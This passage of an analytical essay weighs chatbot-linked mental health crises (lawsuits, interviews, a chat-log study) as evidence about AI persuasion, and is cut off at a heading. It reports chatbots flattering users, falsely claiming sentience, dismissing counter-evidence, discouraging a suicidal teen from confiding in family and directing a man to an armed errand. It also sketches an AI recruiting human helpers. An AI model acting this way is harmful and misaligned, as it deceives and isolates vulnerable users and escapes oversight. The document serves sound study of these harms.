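# Chatbot crisis cases as evidence about AI persuasion and manipulation

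## What the crisis cases are and what they might show about AI influence

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which have learned from enormous quantities of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever the user types. Most people use chatbots for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday, drafting an email or writing code. Since about 2025, however, journalists, psychiatrists and families have described crises among some heavy users. Some became sure that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it had helped them find a truth about the universe that nobody else could see. Some hid what was happening from the people closest to them, and some harmed themselves or others.

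These cases matter to psychiatrists and to people who worry about AI systems that influence humans on purpose. If a chatbot can lead someone to lose touch with reality when nobody intends it to, a system built or inclined to influence people might have a much stronger effect. But that inference depends on how much the chatbot contributed and how much came from the person, which is often unclear from the cases.

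### Terms

Delusions are false beliefs that are "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", in the words of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, as quoted in the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A man who thinks his neighbours can read his mind, and who takes their denials as proof that they are hiding it, has a delusion, whereas someone who believes a false rumour about his neighbours and drops it once he learns better was only mistaken.

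Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. It may include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disordered thought. A student who hears voices commenting on her and can no longer string her sentences together is psychotic in this full sense. Many of the chatbot cases may not be. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, examined 17 of them with colleagues. As he explained in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, they seemed to show clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought of a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. (His cases came from media reports, and a reporter can easily miss a symptom that a clinician would ask about.)

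Another problem with the popular name "AI psychosis" is that it implies a cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, argued for "AI-associated psychosis" instead. The term covers psychosis that begins or worsens alongside heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis and does not specify what caused the illness.

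Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear rather than what is accurate. In an example from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a user asked GPT-4 which country grew the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly answered China. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologised and switched to India.

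Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, honest or not. A doctor who goes through the trial results with a patient until he agrees to take his tablets has persuaded him. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them good reasons, as when a caller tells a frightened pensioner that she will lose her savings unless she transfers them within the hour. Manipulation in this sense doesn't have to be intentional, so a chatbot that flatters a lonely person into a false belief may be exploiting a weakness even if neither the chatbot nor anyone else was aiming at that result.

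### How chatbots learn to agree

A chatbot starts out as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Its developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training that commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores replies by how much people would probably like them. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The procedure is not designed to produce flattery, but if the people marking replies tend to prefer ones that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and the chatbot can learn it too.

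Sharma and colleagues looked for that preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset belonging to Anthropic, the AI company where most of them worked. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then calculated which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the chance that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

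Training can enlarge a small lean, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. In their idealised version, training reweights every possible reply $y$ to a message $x$ according to its reward $r$:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of the reply before this training, $\pi_\beta$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and agreeing scores one point higher than correcting the mistake. At $\beta = 1$ agreement rises to about 73%, and at $\beta = 3$ to about 95%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, $\beta = 1$ would raise that to less than 3%. So the danger is greatest where the model did not strongly favor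 one answer before training. That is plausibly the situation when a user claims to have had a private revelation, but not when a user gets a capital city wrong.

Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies that agreed with a user's error and replies that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts containing an error, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing replies by reward then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the prompts where correction scored higher. The prompts were factual questions with an answer key, so the share of prompts where agreement scores higher could be quite different for emotional or spiritual claims.

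Human approval also explains only part of the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Every base model shifted its answers towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version did, including those trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions.

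Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings played a part in the best-known episode. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million.

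OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had combined badly. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its pre-launch checks, and it launched the model because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

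This is good evidence that a developer can accidentally make a chatbot much more agreeable, and that users' approval is a poor way to detect the problem. It is much weaker evidence about how agreeable chatbots affect people, because OpenAI described the model's replies and published no measurement of how anyone's beliefs changed during those few days.

### Two threat models

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and to whom. People who cite the crisis cases as a warning tend to have one of two threat models in mind, and the cases provide different evidence about each.

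In the mass persuasion model, an AI system, or the government or company running it, talks to millions of people and shifts what many of them believe about a vaccine, a candidate or a war. Each shift can be slight. The important measure is the average difference between people who had the conversations and people who did not, and in a close election a couple of points would be enough to change the result.

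In the recruitment model, an AI system needs a few people to act for it, such as by carrying a parcel, renting a room, plugging in a device, or keeping quiet about something they have noticed. The chatbot's average effect on users hardly matters here, because a system that failed with 9,999 people in every 10,000 would still find a hundred helpers among a million. The important questions are whether a chatbot can influence a small share of users much more than the rest, and whether the system can find them.

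The crisis cases look far more like recruitment than mass persuasion. They involve long, intense private exchanges, and some of the people come to trust the chatbot over their own families. But a recruiter has to move people towards a goal the recruiter has chosen. A man convinced that he has overturned physics is in serious trouble, but he is no use as an accomplice. The ability to unsettle someone may be quite different from the ability to direct what they do.

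### Two readings of the same cases

One interpretation, which can be called the influence reading, is that chatbots shift people's views in general, and the crises are extreme cases of something that happens to many users in milder form. The best support comes from experiments on ordinary people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than those who talked to a version that pushed back. They also trusted the sycophantic version more. The effects remained after the researchers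 controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they concluded in the 2025 preprint of the paper that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable people.

That is a reason to doubt that chatbots can sway only people who are ill. But the effect is far from a delusion. The participants reported how they felt about a quarrel right after one chat, and most people in a quarrel are already somewhat inclined to think they are right.

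On the vulnerability reading, the people in these cases were already close to illness and happened to be talking to a chatbot when it came. For comparison, Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a great many showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a similar sign. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in a first episode of psychosis (the first time they have psychotic symptoms, whatever the cause) often type questions about their delusional perceptions into search engines, and a chatbot can now take the search engine's place. Delusions also involved new technology before chatbots. Morrin mentions patients who believed that radios were listening to them or that satellites were spying on them.

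Many researchers take a position in between. Sarma himself accepts that a chatbot might worsen an episode, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had one anyway. The review *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes a loop in which a vulnerable person uses the chatbot heavily, which then worsens the illness. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that both readings can be true, since AI may start the spiral without creating the biological conditions for it. It helps to distinguish amplification, which strengthens a belief or impulse the user already had, from induction, which produces a new one. *Characterizing the spiral* summarises a typology by Flathers and colleagues that draws much the same distinction between the chatbot as "amplifier" and as "catalyst".

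The intermediate position should not reassure anyone worried about recruitment, because a recruiter could do a lot by amplification alone if enough people already have the impulse it wants to use. Which reading is right matters more for mass persuasion, since an effect confined to people near psychosis would barely change the average across a population.

### What would make a case evidence

A case supports one reading over the other only if that reading makes it more likely. For example, a woman might talk to a chatbot ten hours a day and come to believe that it is a god. Both readings predict roughly this. Some people will end up like her if chatbots have great power over minds, or if people in early psychosis spend their hours on, and build their delusions around, whatever is at hand. The chatbot's presence in the story doesn't help decide between the readings, because no reporter would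 have filed the story under "AI psychosis" without it.

Other details can help distinguish the two readings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot would introduce the central idea in half of cases if the influence reading were true and in a tenth if the vulnerability reading were true. A case in which the chatbot clearly introduced the idea is then five times as likely on the influence reading, so odds of one to four against that reading should become five to four in favour. Ten more cases in which nobody knows who raised the idea should not change the odds. "No history of mental illness" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people having a first episode have, by definition, not had one before.

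Most of the published cases are newspaper accounts or clinical reports of one person, and they lack three things that would help to tell the interpretations apart. One is the number of people who used chatbots in a similar way and came to no harm. With 500 million weekly users, some are certain to have a crisis by coincidence. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots (a round figure for illustration), that would be 50,000 users a year, many of whom would presumably have been using a chatbot at the time.

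A case on its own also has no comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot, or who used one that disagreed with them, so it cannot show what would have happened otherwise. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes a patient whose case involved a drug, mania and an agreeable chatbot, and one case cannot show how much each contributed. Sarma's group is collecting chat logs from patients at its clinics to compare with what it knows about their mental health. That should show whether the logs change as people fall ill. But everyone in the study is already a patient, so it cannot show how often similar conversations leave other people unharmed.

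The last missing piece of evidence is a record of what the person believed before talking to the chatbot. Relatives reconstruct this afterwards, when they know the outcome, and they may remember either a perfectly healthy man or a long series of warning signs. A chat log is better evidence because each message is dated, but it starts only with the first message. Someone who asks a chatbot about a hidden pattern in the numbers around him may have been noticing the pattern for weeks.

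## Individual cases: what users came to believe, whom they stopped telling and what they did

Most public information about individual crises comes from people with a stake in them, either former users describing their own breakdowns or families suing the company whose chatbot a relative had been using. The complaint that opens a lawsuit sets out what the plaintiff's lawyers intend to prove. In these cases it quotes chat logs, sometimes at length, but the lawyers pick the passages, and the company tends to reply by picking others. The quotations are probably genuine, since the company holds the same log and could easily object, but the lawyers' account of what happened is still an allegation.

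### Secrets of the universe

Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before he asked it about the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world we experience is a computer program. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that he came to believe he was trapped in a false world and could escape it. According to a summary by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, he followed the chatbot's advice to give up sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and to take more ketamine. He also cut off his friends and family.

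Ketamine can make the world feel unreal, so it is hard to say how much of his state in the later stages came from ChatGPT's replies and how much from the drug. But if the account is right, he changed his medication because ChatGPT recommended it, which is persuasion whatever his mental state was.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, became convinced in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery with alarming consequences for computer security, and he wrote to government agencies to warn them. He has told reporters that he was helped to stop believing it by describing the theory to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which rated it very unlikely to be true. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that he is now one of eight plaintiffs suing OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically and damaged his livelihood and relationships. OpenAI answered that it trains ChatGPT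 to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world help.

Brooks gave up his belief when another chatbot contradicted it, so perhaps he was never clinically deluded and the first chatbot, which sounded expert, had only misinformed him. Or the belief may already have been weakening, which would explain why he wanted a second opinion. If he was only misinformed, his case is more worrying as evidence about persuasion, because people don't have to be ill to be misinformed.

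Tom Millar, a 53-year-old former prison officer in Sudbury, Canada, first used ChatGPT in 2024 to write letters for a compensation claim over post-traumatic stress disorder. In April 2025 he asked it about the speed of light, and he remembers the reply as "Nobody's ever thought of things this way." Within weeks he had sent dozens of papers to scientific journals. He told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026) that he believed he had solved fusion energy and unified physics, and that he had applied to succeed Pope Francis with ChatGPT's help in writing the application. He spent his savings on purchases such as a US$10,000 telescope. A hospital twice admitted him to its psychiatric ward against his will. His wife left him in September 2025, and about a month later he began to doubt his beliefs.

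AFP's reporter saw the nearly 400-page book in which Millar set out his theory, so Millar was clearly absorbed in it. The account of the chatbot's first flattering reply relies on his memory, and that reply is the most important detail for deciding whether he or the chatbot started the spiral.

Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant in Amsterdam, started the role-play himself. He had written novels with a female protagonist, and he gave one to ChatGPT and instructed it to speak as her. Weeks later the character, Eva, was telling him that his attention had made her conscious. He hired two developers at €120 an hour each to build an app around her, and when he proposed capturing 10% of the market, the chatbot replied that this was entirely possible. He lost €100,000, was hospitalized three times and attempted suicide, according to Antena 3's *Când chatbotul devine periculos*, a Romanian report that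 relays an interview in the Guardian. Biesma says that he had never had a mental illness, that he smoked a little cannabis some evenings, as he had for years without trouble, and that working from home had left him somewhat isolated.

Biesma asked for a fictional woman, and the chatbot created one. By his account, he did not ask her to claim to be conscious, and he spent the money because of that claim. The case therefore contains both amplification and induction, and classifying it as only one would require deciding which message counted as the start.

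### Cases with an earlier illness

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025, and then himself. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online, so what the chatbot told him is easier to examine than in most cases, although he chose what to post.

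ChatGPT assured Soelberg that he was not insane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". When he became suspicious of the new packaging on a bottle of vodka, the chatbot agreed that it fitted a covert attempt to kill him. When he asked it to search a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages, it found symbols that it connected with his mother and a demon. The suspicion about the bottle was his own, but with the receipt he suspected only that there was something to find, and the chatbot came up with the content.

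His troubles began years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built on it. Even the plaintiff's wording implies that the delusional thinking started with him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filing.

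Michael Lines, a 34-year-old powerlifter from California, learned that he had bipolar disorder shortly after a traumatic brain injury. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 July 2026 (Ionescu, 2026, *Noi acuzații la adresa ChatGPT, într-un proces deschis de un bărbat*). According to Legal Reader's *California Man Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Encouraged Him to Attempt Suicide*, his lawyers say that he repeatedly mentioned his medication in the chats. They allege that ChatGPT nonetheless affirmed his belief that he was an incarnation of Jesus Christ, and later presented itself as a divine being that could guide his mission. His manic episode lasted weeks. He told the chatbot that he was thinking of suicide, received a reply that his lawyers read as encouragement, and attempted it. Law enforcement officers found him in time. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to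 seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

Bipolar disorder can produce manic episodes with religious delusions when no chatbot is involved, so the vulnerability reading is easiest to defend in this case. Lines claims only that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse. That is plausible, and in some circumstances it would be enough for a court to hold a company responsible, but it is weak evidence about influence in general. His case is more informative about safeguards, because he had typed into the conversation the facts that would have made a careful person wary.

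### Errands in the physical world

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his father sued Google in March 2026. Gavalas had started using Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. According to the complaint, the exchanges turned into something like a romance within days. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports that, according to the family's lawyers, he came to believe that Gemini was his sentient "AI wife", that he had to free her and that federal agents were pursuing him.

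Gemini then allegedly sent him on missions. In the one the lawyers describe most fully, it told him to go to a storage facility near Miami International Airport, intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. He drove more than 90 minutes to get there, with knives and tactical gear, but no truck came. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* adds that he once asked whether he was in a role-playing game so realistic that a player might doubt it was a game. According to the complaint, Gemini dismissed the question. When he sent a photograph of a nearby car's licence plate, Gemini claimed to have checked it and said that the people in question had followed him home. The lawyers allege that Gemini eventually encouraged him to see his death as a way of joining it.

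Google offered its condolences and said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that its models are not perfect.

If the quoted messages are complete enough to be fair, this case comes closer than the others to the recruitment model. A man went to a particular place at a particular time, prepared to do something violent, because a chatbot told him to. Nobody had chosen the goal, however. The truck, the robot and the agents seem to have come out of a thriller that the two of them were in effect writing together, whereas a real recruiter would have needed the truck to exist. The case is still evidence that people will comply, because he believed in the truck when he got into the car. But it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot could plan, because sending someone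 to meet a truck that doesn't exist takes no knowledge of the world.

Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76, had been exchanging romantic messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie", which repeatedly told him that she was real and invited him to an address in New York. His family tried to talk him out of the trip but could not. He fell while hurrying for a train in New Jersey and died of his injuries in March 2025. He had begun to have episodes of confusion earlier that year, so his case shows how little a chatbot may need to do to influence someone who can no longer check its claims. Few people would call that persuasive skill, but a recruiter could still exploit the same vulnerability.

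### Not telling the family

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November, and died by suicide in April 2025. No one has alleged that he was delusional or believed an outlandish theory. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, learned of the conversations when they searched his phone after his death. They sued OpenAI and Altman that August and included his chat logs in the complaint.

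According to the complaint, Adam had relied on his family for emotional support, especially his brother, but he drew away from them over those months and never told his parents that he was suicidal. His parents say ChatGPT told him that his brother had only met the version of him that Adam let him see. When Adam raised the idea of telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged him. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and step in, the chatbot urged him not to and offered their conversation as the place where someone would truly see him.

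In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around the safeguards by claiming to be inventing a character. It also said he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored him when he repeatedly reached out to them.

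These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A log that long can contain a hundred referrals to a helpline and also the few messages that steered a boy away from his mother, and his parents accept that the chatbot repeatedly advised him to seek help. The number of referrals doesn't settle what happened on the evening when he was deciding whether to tell her. But he might not have told her even without the discouraging messages. Teenagers hid suicidal thoughts from their parents long before there were chatbots, and if OpenAI is right that he had already turned to other people and been disappointed, he had his own reason to stop trying.

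Sycophancy explains some discouragement of this kind but perhaps not Adam's case. A suit filed in June 2026 over the death of a 24-year-old Canadian woman, called Alice in the complaint, shows the simpler pattern, in which the model adopts the user's view. ChatGPT suggested a suicide hotline, she rejected the suggestion, and the chatbot then "mirrored Alice's own language and became critical of the crisis lines, too", according to the complaint as quoted by Legal Reader. Adam, by his parents' account, wanted his family to find out, so a model that simply agreed with him would have encouraged him to let them.

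The reply might instead have come from a style of intimacy that the model had picked up from the conversation, in which a close confidant says "stay and talk to me". A warm friend could write the same sentence without meaning to cut Adam off from his mother. Under this explanation, no person or system intended to isolate Adam, but the message may still have done so.

That possibility deserves attention because isolating people is a well-known way to control them, used by abusive partners and described by researchers on cults. Most of us find out that we are wrong from other people, who can also take away the car keys, call a doctor or sit up with us all night. Someone who confides only in the source of a belief loses both that correction and that protection.

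Outside contact turns up repeatedly in stories of recovery, though not always as the cause. Brooks consulted another chatbot. Millar read a news article about another Canadian with a similar experience at about the time he started to question his own. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, describes a man named Jim who had never had psychosis or mania before a spiral involving the chatbot Grok. He had already recovered when he came across an article about such cases, which explained what had happened to him.

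Most of the isolation in these cases did not require a chatbot message discouraging contact with other people. Millar talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day after nobody wanted to hear about his breakthroughs, and he admits that he was irritating everyone around him. Biesma lay on the sofa talking to Eva after his wife had gone to bed. Long hours with a chatbot leave less time for other people, and someone who believes he has a world-changing secret is tiring to be around. Soelberg didn't hide from his mother, but he came to see her as the enemy and ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", as his best friend. Gavalas saw the federal government as the threat, and a man who thinks that agents are watching his house may well stop confiding in visitors.

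Etienne Brisson, a Canadian who founded a support group after a relative's crisis, gives one of the few descriptions of what a chatbot wrote while a family was trying to intervene. The family had his relative admitted to hospital for three weeks to break the hold of his beliefs. In California Insider's *AI-Induced Delusions Are Driving Some Users to Psych Wards, Suicide*, Brisson recalls the chatbot's message as "The world doesn't understand what's going on. I love you." This is a relative's recollection in a small outlet, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it resembles what the Raines quote from a log, and telling a user that the world doesn't understand could make a worried family look like part of the problem.

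### The cases side by side

| User and chatbot | Belief | Contact with other people | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Torres, ChatGPT | He was trapped in a simulated world | Cut off friends and family | Stopped medication, took more ketamine | Press reports |
| Allan Brooks, ChatGPT | He had made a mathematical discovery | Alleges damage to his relationships | Wrote to government agencies | Interviews and his own complaint |
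| Tom Millar, ChatGPT | He had unified physics | Grew isolated; his wife left | Spent his savings, applied to be pope | Interview; AFP saw his book |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, ChatGPT | His mother was poisoning him | Saw her as an enemy and the chatbot as a friend | Killed her and himself | Medical examiners, his own posts, the estate's complaint |
| Michael Lines, ChatGPT | He was Jesus Christ | No claim in press reports of the suit | Attempted suicide | Complaint |
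| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini | He had a sentient "AI wife" to free | Allegedly told that agents were watching him | Allegedly drove armed to a site near an airport; died by suicide | Complaint |
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | No delusion alleged | Allegedly dissuaded from telling his mother | Died by suicide | Complaint with chat logs; OpenAI's court filing |

The users' beliefs differed far more than their readiness to act on them. Millar lost his savings because of his theory of the universe. Raine, who died, had no strange beliefs, so a test only for delusions in chat logs would have missed him.

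### How far to trust a complaint or an interview

None of the sources in the table is a court's finding about cause. A judge who allows a case to proceed has decided only that the plaintiff would have a case if the alleged facts were true, though journalists sometimes report the decision as if the judge had endorsed the case. In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother's suit go ahead against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined at that point to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and did not find that the chatbot had caused the death.

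Sworn testimony from a witness with no financial stake is better evidence. A state forensic psychologist, who had no share in any damages from OpenAI, testified that a man in Maine who killed his wife in February 2025 had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that she had become part machine. Psychiatric case reports have the same advantage. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient whose history and physical condition doctors had checked. In the Maine case, however, the figure of 14 hours a day measures only how much the man used ChatGPT, and does not show whether he fell ill before the heavy use began.

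Complaints have another bias. To win money from a company, a plaintiff has to show that its product caused the harm, so lawyers have a strong incentive to describe the user as healthy beforehand. Another suit against Google, reported in Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, concerns a 13-year-old in North Carolina whose parents call her "once-healthy". That may be accurate, but their lawyers would have reason to say it either way. The company has the opposite incentive, and OpenAI's answer to the Raines' suit emphasizes the years before ChatGPT.

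News coverage is also selective. Chung (2026) studied media reports of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI and found that they concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. Of the 60 articles with usable data on regulation, 51 called for it. A user who believed for two weeks that he had disproved Einstein, then told his sister, realized his mistake and went back to work would not make the news. Such cases may be the most common kind or very rare, and readers can't tell which from newspapers.

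### The Human Line Project's counts

The nearest thing to a register is the Human Line Project, the support group that Brisson started in March 2025. He received ten responses in the first week, and six of the respondents claimed a hospital admission or a death, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. Later in 2025, Futurism reported that more than 50 people had filled in the project's online form. A radio report carried by Michigan Public (2026) in January put the group at around 200 members. A paper published in February 2026 cites almost 300 cases, 14 deaths and five wrongful death suits. The Logic later reported that the project had helped 357 people since its founding, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* counts about 400 members.

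These numbers measure different things. The members include friends and relatives as well as "spiralers", the group's word for people who went through a crisis themselves, so 400 members could mean considerably fewer than 400 crises. A form submission is a claim by someone who was worried enough to look for a form. People often find the group through news stories about it, so membership could have grown from ten to several hundred in about a year because of more coverage, even if crises did not become more common.

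The count is a fair lower limit on how many people believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Dividing 357 by ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users gives less than one in a million, but this can't be used as a rate because nobody knows what fraction of those affected ever hear of the group.

The same people also tend to appear in several kinds of evidence. Brooks is an interviewee, a plaintiff and, since October 2025, the project's first employee. The project referred 12 of the 19 cases in a Stanford study of chat logs. Similar accounts in a newspaper profile, a lawsuit and an academic paper may therefore all describe the same person's spiral.

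### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If the lawyers for Gavalas's father quote his messages accurately, a chatbot's text can send an armed man to an airport. If Biesma's account of his history is accurate, a person can have such a crisis without a previous diagnosis. The best-supported fact of this kind comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times, and Google says that Gemini gave Gavalas a hotline many times. Both users died, so repeated referrals to a helpline are not a sufficient safeguard, and neither side has reason to dispute this.

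Such cases can't show how often this happens, however many are collected. The seven rows of the table above include four suicides or suicide attempts, but that proportion is meaningless because the rows were chosen to differ from one another and came from a pool that journalists and lawyers had already filtered for severity.

The cases also cannot establish why it happened. Soelberg's posts record what the chatbot replied and what he did next, but not what he would have done if the chatbot had told him it was an ordinary receipt.

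## Chat logs: what the chatbots said as delusions grew

Lawyers, reporters or the users themselves chose nearly every chatbot message quoted so far. A complete log also contains the messages no one would quote, so researchers can count how often a chatbot did something. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Stanford University, did this with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically.

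Many of the 19 participants came through the Human Line Project, and others had appeared in widely read news stories. The researchers replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers in the logs with invented ones. The longest of the 4,761 conversations ran to 5,067 messages, and one person contributed 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total. GPT-4o wrote 81% of the replies for which the logs recorded the model. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and the researchers had no official diagnoses.

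Nine of the logs involve a novel pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine discuss AI sentience. In six, the user took up rituals, such as a set greeting meant to prove that the same chatbot was still there. Three users felt someone was watching them. One person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

To count behaviours in so many messages, the researchers wrote 28 definitions, which they call codes. Some cover what the user does, such as expressing a delusion, and others cover what the chatbot does, such as claiming to be conscious. The researchers used a language model to score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each definition, with the three previous messages as context. Scores above a cut-off counted as a match.

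Averaged across the 19 participants, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. Each participant has equal weight in these averages, including the one with 121,415 messages.

### How far to trust the counts

The researchers checked the language model's work on 560 messages. For each code, they used ten messages that the model had flagged and ten random ones. Three people judged every message without seeing the model's answer. The model agreed with the human majority at a kappa of .566, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another only slightly better, at .613, which means that much of the difficulty lies in the definitions.

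However, the model's mistakes were mostly to apply codes that the human majority did not. In the 280 randomly drawn checks, it applied a code 49 times, while the human majority applied one 25 times. The published rates are therefore probably too high on average, perhaps by a lot.

Some codes are much more reliable than others. When the model marked a message as claiming sentience, most human raters agreed with it in 13 of 14 cases, so the 21.2% figure is fairly reliable. For grand significance, most raters agreed with the model in only 4 of 13 cases, and they hardly agreed with one another (kappa .167). The 37.5% figure for grand significance is therefore one of the least reliable in the study, and the true share could be well below it. Grand claims were still clearly common, because every participant received at least five messages that the model marked this way.

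### How a reply enlarged an idea

In one common kind of reply, the chatbot restated what the user had said, extended it beyond anything the user had claimed, and then called the idea or the user exceptional. When one user remarked that an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient, the chatbot proposed exploring this further because "honestly, it's a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

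Each of those moves is ordinary in conversation. A good teacher restates a student's half-formed idea and takes it a step further. But the chatbot user gets back a better version of the idea he typed, apparently with an expert's approval, and may then treat that version as his own. If he types it in, the chatbot can enlarge it again.

Two other behaviours could protect an idea once it had grown. The chatbot dismissed or explained away counter-evidence in 2.7% of its messages, as when it told a user that a failed first run only meant that the project was still in an early phase of checking. It claimed a unique bond with the user, of the sort that other people could not offer, in 7.7%. Both are rare next to praise, but someone may need to hear only a few times that the evidence against him doesn't count, and 16 of the 19 participants received at least five dismissals. (None of the 20 messages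 used to check the dismissal code was a clear example, so nobody knows how accurate that count is.)

Moore and colleagues counted behaviours message by message. They did not test whether the spirals moved through restating, extending, praising, dismissing and bonding in that order.

The short summaries of the logs show more clearly who introduced which ideas. In one, the user brought articles and friends' opinions that cast doubt on the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that discovering a suppressed truth had put the user in danger. In another, a user came to believe he could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. In a third, the user asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a "Stillness Wave Theory", which they developed together. The third user wanted something extraordinary, but the chatbot supplied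 the content in all three logs, so amplification alone doesn't describe these cases well.

### Romance and long conversations

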